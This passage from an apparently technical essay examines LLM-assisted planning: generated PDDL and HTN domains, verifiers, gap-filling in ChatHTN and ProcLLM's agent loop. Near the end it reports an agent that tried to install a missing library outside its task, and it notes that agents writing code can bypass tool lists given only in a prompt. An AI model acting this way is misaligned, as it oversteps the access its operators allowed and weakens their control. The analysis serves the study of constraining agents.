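Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, tests PDDL problem files instead of domains. It pairs written descriptions with reference files. Vyas and colleagues ran 20 language models on 13,203 of these pairs, with no examples in the prompt. LLaMA-3.1-405B did best, but only about 32% of its files were equivalent to the reference, and about 11% on the longest problems. Ranking the models by how often their files parsed would have been misleading, because GPT-4o mini ranked first on that measure but was among the worst for equivalence.

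In tests of NL2Plan, where GPT-4 wrote the PDDL model, the planner returned 13 plans for 15 tasks, and three of the 13 were invalid. Gestrin and colleagues describe the system's plans as sound "for the task model", a qualification that matters because the model itself can be wrong. In one of the three invalid cases, GPT-4 had wrongly described a car's boot as open. In the other two, which involved a puzzle on a graph, it had defined points as neighbours in one direction only. The domains for all three tasks also contained a fault that would have stopped the planner from finding any plan if the problem file had been correct.

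These language models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the results of Rosa and colleagues with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 show that the gap hasn't closed. LODGE's success with the round table shows that a flawed domain model can also be good enough for the tasks in a test, and its flaws may matter only in a later task.

The evidence for HDDL is weaker because nobody knows how many of L2HP's 17 solvable models described the right problem. Puerta-Merino and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair written descriptions with correct HTN models, which would at least allow comparisons like those made for PDDL.

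### The LLM-Modulo argument

Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known argument for trusting plans that pass symbolic checks. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), they propose that a language model suggest candidate plans and that external verifiers test them. The argument has three steps:

1. The verifiers are sound, so they accept only plans that are correct relative to their model.
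2. The system returns only plans that the verifiers accept.
3. Therefore every plan that the system returns is correct relative to that model, however unreliable the language model is.

This argument is valid, and ChatHTN's soundness proof works the same way. The argument doesn't depend on the claim in the paper's title, which results from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since undermined. A better language model only shortens the wait for an acceptable plan.

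But users want plans that work in the world, which requires the verifiers' model to describe the world accurately. In the conference version of the paper, Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models can help supply this model too. If nobody corrects the result, the argument no longer shows that the plans will work. The verifiers check plans against the model, but nothing similar checks the model itself, so such a system would accept the overseas truck at the first attempt.

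Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish between supplying approximate knowledge about planning and producing executable plans, and they say that many claims about language models confuse the two. The distinction is a good one, but it strengthens the objection, because they describe language models as approximate sources of knowledge, and a domain model built from approximate knowledge can be only approximately right.

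The best defence of the framework is that correcting a domain model takes far less time than reviewing each plan by hand. A company may use one model for thousands of deliveries, so an expert who adds the missing condition to the drive operator fixes all of them at once. Oswald and colleagues describe an earlier system by Guan, Kambhampati and others in which people correct the generated domain before the planner uses it. This does provide a guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the people who made the corrections, and any fault they miss also affects thousands of deliveries.

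### Hand-written operators, generated methods

The most direct answer to the objection is to have people write the operators and the language model write only the methods. With a correct drive operator, the overseas drive fails its precondition no matter what the methods contain. If people also write the intended effects, a method that leaves the package in the truck also fails.

This division of labour gives the language model the job it does worse. In Sinha's experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote almost perfect operators and much worse methods. The arrangement is still better, even if it leads to more mistakes, because the planner can catch mistakes in methods by testing them against the operators, while the files contain nothing to test the operators against.

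This takes a moderate amount of work, because domains usually have few operators. The version of Logistics that Oswald and colleagues used has six. If this is too much work, a language model could draft the operators for an expert to correct.

People can leave out conditions too, such as having enough fuel for a flight. This approach therefore brings a hybrid up to the standard of a conventional HTN planner, with the same weaknesses.

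### A second author

Another option is to have someone else write the intended effects without seeing the methods. This lowers r, the share of matching mistakes, and takes little work because most tasks need only a line or two. However, it helps only with faulty methods, because correct effects can't expose a faulty operator, as the overseas truck example shows.

A second author would have to write a second set of operators. Two language models could each write the domain from the same description, and a validator could test each domain's optimal plans in the other, as Oswald and colleagues did with their reference domains. If only one domain allows trucks to cross oceans, a plan that drives a truck overseas will fail in the other, and a person can decide which domain is right. The method would miss any mistake that both models make, and they might share quite a few because they train on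 much of the same text and would start from the same incomplete description.

Asking the same model to review its own work is a weaker check still. NL2Plan uses a second instance of GPT-4 as a reviewer. In the step that lists object types, the reviewer's feedback helped remove 88% of the invalid ones. In the steps that arrange the types and list the actions, it led to no useful changes. When GPT-4 reviewed finished actions, it gave advice on 53% of them, and 21% of that advice would have made the action worse.

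### Simulators and held-out plans

A simulator can test operators because it has its own rules for what happens. In a simulator with a map of roads, a truck sent overseas wouldn't arrive, and a program like LODGE would detect that the expected effect was missing. But the simulator must include the relevant fact. One that moves a truck to whatever coordinates the plan specifies would let it cross the ocean. If a language model wrote the simulator from the same description as the domain, both could contain the same mistake.

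The known good plans that help repair methods are another source of independent evidence if people wrote them. These plans must be **held out**, meaning the language model never sees them while writing or repairing the domain. Otherwise it could adjust the domain to fit those plans and leave the rest of the domain wrong.

Exposing the faulty drive operator would require testing a plan that should fail, such as one in which a truck drives across an ocean, and people may not think to write that test.

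The number of tests matters as well. If a fault affects 5% of problems, 20 randomly chosen tests all miss it with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

It takes 59 tests to bring this below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to problems like those in the tests. For example, testing a domain on local deliveries doesn't establish that it is correct for deliveries abroad.

### Human review

A person who knows the job can judge both what the user meant and how the world works, which no program can do from the files. NL2Plan lets the user inspect and correct the result of every step. One of its experiments suggests that a little guidance can help a lot. With a plain description of the graph puzzle, it solved one of three tasks. It solved all three when the description also specified that each move should consist of two actions, one to add a point and one to remove a point.

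Reviewers are especially likely to overlook a missing condition because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reader who checks each line of the faulty drive operator will find that every line is true. A fixed template, like the one for restating a user's request, could turn the operator into the sentence "A truck can drive from any place to any other place," which most people would object to at once.

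Before anyone uses a new domain, the planner could also help the reviewer by solving a few typical problems in it and listing the shortest plans. The plan that drives a truck from one continent to another would be near the top of the list, and the reviewer doesn't need to know PDDL or HDDL to see that it's impossible. This is half of the test by Oswald and colleagues, with a person judging the plans instead of a reference domain.

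## Does an explicit hierarchy keep behaviour within bounds?

An HTN planner with a fixed library can return only plans that its methods produce, even when other actions would work as well. This limit is much looser when a language model may fill gaps with any action in the domain, and looser still when the hierarchy only directs a language-model agent that carries out the steps in its own way. Hsiao and colleagues found that such direction can greatly raise an agent's success rate, but in their system a language model decides when each step is finished, and the agent can run any code it writes.

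### The plans a library permits

In Höller and colleagues' formal definition of HDDL, a planner may add ordering constraints to the tasks that decomposition yields, but may not add or drop a task. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences*, a 2019 paper, treats the solution as a tree that grows from the initial task. Every action in a plan therefore has a chain of tasks above it that explains why it is there.

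A small delivery shows how much this excludes. A sealed package and truck1 are at src, and the package has to get to dest in the same city. The domain has ten possible actions:

| Action | Variants |
|---|---|
| Drive truck1 | From src to dest, or back |
| Load the package | At src, or at dest |
| Unload the package | At src, or at dest |
| Send the package by bicycle courier | From src to dest, or back |
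| Open the package | At src, or at dest |

The number of sequences with one to six steps is

10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,110.

Most of the sequences can't run, because they unload an empty truck or drive the truck from a place where it isn't. If the package can be opened only once, and only outside the truck, 1,036 sequences can run, and 387 of those end with the package at dest. If a library's only method for a local delivery is one truck leg, with truckTransportM below it, the library permits exactly one of the 387: load, drive, unload.

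The other 386 include a good plan, which is to send the package by courier in a single step. The planner excludes it whether the library's author left the courier out because it is uninsured or simply forgot it.

The methods in a fixed library restrict the form of a plan, but they don't always keep the number of possible plans so small. For example, the recursive "get to" method in the HDDL paper permits routes of any length, including ones that go round in circles.

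How much the restriction matters depends on what the hierarchy is for. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) describes a change of view among planning researchers. Around 2000, most regarded a hierarchy as advice that speeds up the search. Many have since come to treat it as part of the domain's "physics", the rules for what can happen. In one of the paper's examples, the hierarchy keeps track of where each truck is and the state does not. Without the methods, nothing would stop a truck from loading a package in another city. Some restrictions on a plan can't be written as preconditions and effects.

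When a hierarchy encodes physical constraints or permissions, a plan that bypasses it can be wrong even if every action is applicable and the plan achieves its goal. Bypassing the hierarchy does not make a working plan any worse if the hierarchy contains only advice.

### What gap-filling lets in

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues designed ChatHTN to accept any actions from ChatGPT that can run and pass the verifier task. Suppose the small delivery's library lacks truckTransportM. The verifier tests for at(pck, dest), which holds at the end of all 387 sequences, though in 255 of them somebody opens the package on the way. As described, ChatHTN's check for repeated pairs of state and task would reject some of the 387, such as sending the package to dest by courier, back to src and then to dest again, but it would accept "open the package, then call the courier".

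Planning theorists call this kind of freedom **HTN planning with task insertion**, meaning that the planner may add actions that no method supplied. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) covers programs that infer a person's goal from the person's actions. If the only explanation for what someone did includes an action from outside the hierarchy, a planner without task insertion can't handle that explanation. The paper describes this as a limitation of what the hierarchy can express. It is a limitation for recognising goals, since people do take actions outside the hierarchy, such as calling a courier, but it is useful for controlling an agent because it keeps the agent to the actions that the designer's methods supply.

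ChatHTN can make such insertions even for a task with a working method, if a later task fails. If the planner learns from the answers, as the system by Xu and Muñoz-Avila does, one accepted courier delivery can become a permanent method. The planner would then use couriers without another query, even though nobody had decided to allow them.

### Narrowing the set again

A designer can keep gap-filling and add rules for the generated steps. In the small delivery, these rules have the following effect:

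| Rule for the generated steps | Sequences of up to six steps that pass |
|---|---|
| They can run, and the package ends at dest | 387 |
| The same, and nobody opens the package | 132 |
| The same as the first rule, but only driving, loading and unloading are allowed | 12 |
| The same three actions, in at most three steps | 1 |

The second row uses a **forbidden-state condition**, a fact that must never become true. The planner should test it after every action. Testing only the final state would be enough here, because an opened package would still show up in it, but that test would miss a truck that had already crossed a closed bridge. Someone has to identify each forbidden state in advance, and the domain model has to include the facts that describe it.

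Restricting the actions works better in this example, because it also excludes misuse that nobody thought of. The designer lists the operators that may serve each compound task. ChatHTN's prompt currently includes every operator in the domain, but it could include only those listed for the task. A program should still reject any other operator, since a language model may ignore the list. Of the 12 sequences that remain, 11 are detours, such as driving to dest and back before loading. They waste fuel but do nothing the library's author would have objected to.

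A step limit removes the detours but is a weak rule on its own. With all ten actions available, 17 sequences of at most three steps still deliver the package, and eight of those open it. A limit on queries is also weak on its own. If a planner may make at most q queries and each answer may contain at most L actions, a plan can contain up to q × L generated actions. With 30 queries and six actions per answer, that is 180 actions, and one is enough to do harm. Limits on queries and depth keep the cost down and end runaway searches, but they would rarely have mattered in the tests by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, because ChatHTN stopped after three or four queries on the unsolvable problems.

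A person can also review new methods before they enter the library. This is worth the time if the planner will apply the method to hundreds of deliveries, and a learned method is usually a short, readable list of actions. Unless planning and execution are separate, the steps behind a method will already have run once by the time the learner stores it, so a person should also review them before the first delivery.

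A stricter option lets the model answer only with compound tasks that have human-written methods. Every action in the plan then comes from a method that somebody approved, although the combination may be new. The model could still send a package to the wrong airport and back, but it couldn't call a courier or open the package.

### A hierarchy that directs an agent

The discussion so far concerns a planner that occasionally calls a language model. Hsiao and colleagues describe their system, **ProcLLM**, as the opposite arrangement. A language-model agent does the work, and a hierarchy guides it through a long job.

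The agent works with a small set of files. It can read a description of the problem, the user's request and, in some jobs, a guide to the available tools. It can write to a file of notes, an answer file and, in some jobs, a Python program that the system runs after every change. The process is a loop:

1. A program keeps a list of tasks. If the first task has a method, the program puts the method's subtasks in front of it, and repeats this until the first task has no method.
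2. The program assembles a prompt with the current task, its intended effect, the notes, the agent's last response, its last ten commands and the output of the latest one.
3. The language model chooses one of four actions: read a file, overwrite a file, append to a file, or ask for verification.
4. If it asks for verification, a separate check decides whether the intended effect holds. If so, the program removes the task and moves on. Otherwise, the agent receives feedback and continues with the same task.
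5. The loop ends when no tasks are left or after 100 actions.

For a trip with two flights and a hotel, the hand-written hierarchy in the appendix looks roughly like this:

```
process user request
    take notes on origin, destination, dates and preferences
    choose a departing flight
        understand flights tool
    choose a returning flight
    choose an accommodation
        understand accommodation tool
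```

The subtask "choose a departing flight" is meant to leave the number and cost of a flight that fits the request in the agent's notes. So many of the subtasks are about taking notes because the contents of a file drop out of the prompt after the next action unless the agent has copied them into its notes.

ProcLLM's task network works as a nested checklist, so the hierarchy does less than in an HTN planner. Its methods have no preconditions, and the program takes the first one whose task has the right name. It never tries a second method or backtracks. It also has no operators to predict what the agent's edits will do, so it can't check anything in advance.

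The pseudocode as printed would also break a task down again after finishing all its subtasks, so it would never move past that task. The code in the appendix to the 2025 preprint by Hsiao and colleagues records completed tasks, which presumably prevents this.

### When splitting a job helps

Hsiao and colleagues give a simple condition for when decomposition pays off. Let P be the chance that the agent completes the whole job in one go, and p₁ to pₙ the chances that it completes each of the n subtasks. Splitting the job helps if

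P < p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the agent completes the whole job 40% of the time. If the job is split into three subtasks and the agent completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the job 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is 34%, which is worse than not splitting. The break-even rate is about 74% per subtask for three subtasks and 89% for eight. A finer hierarchy therefore helps only if the smaller tasks are a good deal easier. Hsiao and colleagues expect them to be, because each prompt covers one thing and contains fewer irrelevant details.

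The conference version adds an assumption that the subtasks are independent, meaning that success depends only on a subtask's preconditions and not on what happened earlier. According to a footnote, this holds only to the extent that the verifier and the preconditions are strict enough. Since ProcLLM's methods have no preconditions, the assumption depends entirely on the verifier. If the agent notes the wrong return date and the verifier misses the error, the agent will search for a return flight on the wrong day.

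The travel results offer a partial test. With the hand-written hierarchy, the open model gpt-oss-120b chose a correct departing flight for 81% of the 43 requests, both flights for 60%, and both flights and the hotel for 40%. Dividing each share by the one before gives the success rate for each subtask, counting only requests where everything before it was right:

| Subtask | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 70B |
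|---|---|---|
| Departing flight | 81% | 53% |
| Returning flight | 74% | 78% |
| Hotel | 65% | 28% |

These rates multiply to the overall result whether or not the subtasks are independent, because each rate is conditional on the earlier successes. Nemotron's second row suggests a dependence. The two flight searches are nearly the same job, yet once Nemotron got the first right, its success rate on the second was far higher than its rate on the first. Probably some requests were easier than others, or the agent had worked out how to use the search tool. The paper doesn't include a proper test, which would give the agent a correct departing flight for all 43 requests and measure the return flight alone.

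The quality of the verifier matters more than independence. Suppose that each attempt at a subtask is right 80% of the time, that the agent tries again until the verifier approves, and that the verifier always approves correct work. If it also approves a share f of wrong work, the chance that approved work is right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2f).

| Wrong work that the verifier approves | One subtask right | Four subtasks all right |
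|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 62% |
| All | 80% | 41% |

Depending on its accuracy, a verifier can make a mediocre agent reliable or, if it approves everything, add nothing. Hsiao and colleagues don't report how often their verifier was wrong.

### What the hierarchy added in four tests

The researchers compared three conditions: no hierarchy, one written by people, and one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a hierarchy, the agent had a single task that described the finished job. Programs written by people scored the final answers, so the success rates don't depend on the verifier's opinion. For the hand-written hierarchies, the paper gives these figures:

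| Job | Model | No hierarchy | Hand-written hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights and a hotel, 43 requests | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 40% |
| | Nemotron 70B | 0% | 12% |
| A dish from given ingredients, 20 problems | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 25% |
| | Nemotron 70B | 50% | 80% |
| Blocksworld with nine blocks | gpt-oss-120b | Under 5% | 70% |

In the fourth job, a game called Unit Movement, three groups of soldiers start in different parts of a map, and the agent has to surround a target from at least three sides with enough soldiers on each. The hand-written hierarchy raised the success rate there too, for both the 120-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss.

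The researchers tested Gemini's hierarchies only in Blocksworld and Unit Movement, and in both domains they did better than no hierarchy. The Unit Movement files show that Gemini's hierarchy was less specific than the hand-written one. The hand-written hierarchy has the agent divide the soldiers into three groups, settle on a strategy and then plan each group's moves as a separate task. In Gemini's version, "plan strategy" and "write actions to notes" cover the whole army at once, so the hardest part of the job isn't divided into smaller tasks.

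### Small models ahead of a large one

One of the paper's main claims is that a model with 20 or 70 billion parameters can outperform one with 120 billion if the smaller model is given a hierarchy. In Blocksworld, gpt-oss-20b with the hand-written hierarchy did much better than gpt-oss-120b without one, and often came close to gpt-oss-120b with one. It also beat the unaided gpt-oss-120b in Unit Movement with ten soldiers per group and six needed on each side. At booking trips, Nemotron with a hierarchy scored 12%, while gpt-oss-120b without one scored 0%.

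The recipe job is weaker evidence, because the smaller model, Nemotron, solved half of those problems without any hierarchy, while gpt-oss-120b solved none. Hsiao and colleagues had chosen Nemotron for that job because it was tuned for writing code.

Without a hierarchy, the large model, gpt-oss-120b, failed because it often got stuck rereading its files, whereas Nemotron takes notes without being told to. Hsiao and colleagues point out that for jobs like Blocksworld, adding "and have notes on the request and problem specification" to the single task would relieve the problem, though they doubt it would work for jobs with many goals. They don't report a success rate for this simpler fix, so some of the improvement credited to the hierarchy may come from the instruction to take notes.

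The hand-written Blocksworld hierarchy also includes the subtask "unstack all blocks", which is a complete strategy for the first half of the problem. Once every block is on the table, building the target tower is straightforward. Gemini's hierarchy uses nearly the same strategy, with one subtask for clearing misplaced blocks and another for building the stacks. A baseline that gave the agent this advice in a plain paragraph would show how much the hierarchy contributes beyond the advice in it. The experiments show that procedural knowledge helps these agents, but without that baseline they don't show that the knowledge has to come as a hierarchy.

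### Running time

A hierarchy made each round of the loop slower on average but reduced the number of rounds in three of the four jobs. Overall, jobs didn't take significantly longer with a hierarchy. In Blocksworld, gpt-oss-20b in ProcLLM could be both faster and more successful than gpt-oss-120b.

The exception was the recipe job, where gpt-oss-120b without a hierarchy finished quickly but was always wrong. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that it treated the request as an ordinary question and named a dish without looking anything up. In the other jobs, the agent without a hierarchy usually failed by running out of actions, which makes any method that finishes look fast. Time per correct answer would be a fairer measure, and the hierarchy would do much better on it wherever the agent without one solved nothing.

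### A language model performs the verify step

The code in the preprint's appendix uses a language model to "verify" a task. It sends the model the intended effect, written as an English sentence, and the contents of a few files that the method lists. If the reply contains "PASS: TRUE", the program marks the task as complete. ChatHTN's verifier tasks, by contrast, compare stated effects with a calculated state.

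The prompt contains only the listed files, which keeps it short and helps smaller models judge consistently, but also means that some of the checks can't work. In Gemini's hierarchy, the intended effect of the subtask "read request" is that the agent has read the request file. The only file listed for the check is the request itself, which looks the same whether or not the agent has read it. The hand-written hierarchy has a similar gap. For "move group 1", the verifier receives only the agent's notes. It can confirm that they contain moves, but without the map it can't determine whether two places are neighbours.

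A language model may still be the only practical judge of an effect such as "consistent with request preferences". But a program could check effects that have definite answers, for example by looking up whether a flight exists on the right date or simulating a Blocksworld plan. Hsiao and colleagues had already written such programs to score the final answers. Using them inside the loop would have given some of the tasks a real test, and the language model would have judged only the effects that a program can't check.

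### Guidance and constraint

The three arrangements differ in what their programs enforce:

| | Fixed library | ChatHTN | ProcLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the actions | Methods | Methods, or any operator when ChatGPT answers | Whatever the agent writes |
| What ends a task | All its subtasks are done | Its stated effects hold in the model | A language model approves |
| What the program guarantees | The plan can run and follows from the methods, in the model | The plan can run and has the stated effects, in the model | The order in which the agent receives tasks, a limit of 100 actions, and a list of files for direct access |

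In the first column, the hierarchy is a constraint because the planner never outputs a plan that breaks it. This holds only as far as the operators describe the world correctly. In the third column, the hierarchy is guidance. Even the order of tasks constrains the agent less than it appears to, because all four actions are always available. For example, the program lets the agent write a hotel into the answer file while its current task is to take notes.

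The program enforces the list of files by refusing any other file that the agent tries to open directly. But the agent may also write Python code, which the system runs automatically. In one run, the code needed a library that wasn't installed. Instead of switching to another library, the agent added commands to its program to try to install the missing one. The task network neither called for this nor prevented it. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that neither prompts nor task networks guard sufficiently against unintended behaviour, and they recommend a carefully isolated environment for anyone repeating the work.

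They had left the code unrestricted to give the agent more freedom to solve problems. In the recipe job, for instance, a good solution may need a short program that filters a long list of dishes. Using the hierarchy to constrain the agent would mean giving up some of that freedom. Each lowest-level task could allow only certain tools, much as htn-creator binds actions to tools, so that "choose a departing flight" permits a flight search and a note but no other code. The program that runs the tools would have to enforce the list, because an agent that can write its own code can bypass a list that is only in the prompt.
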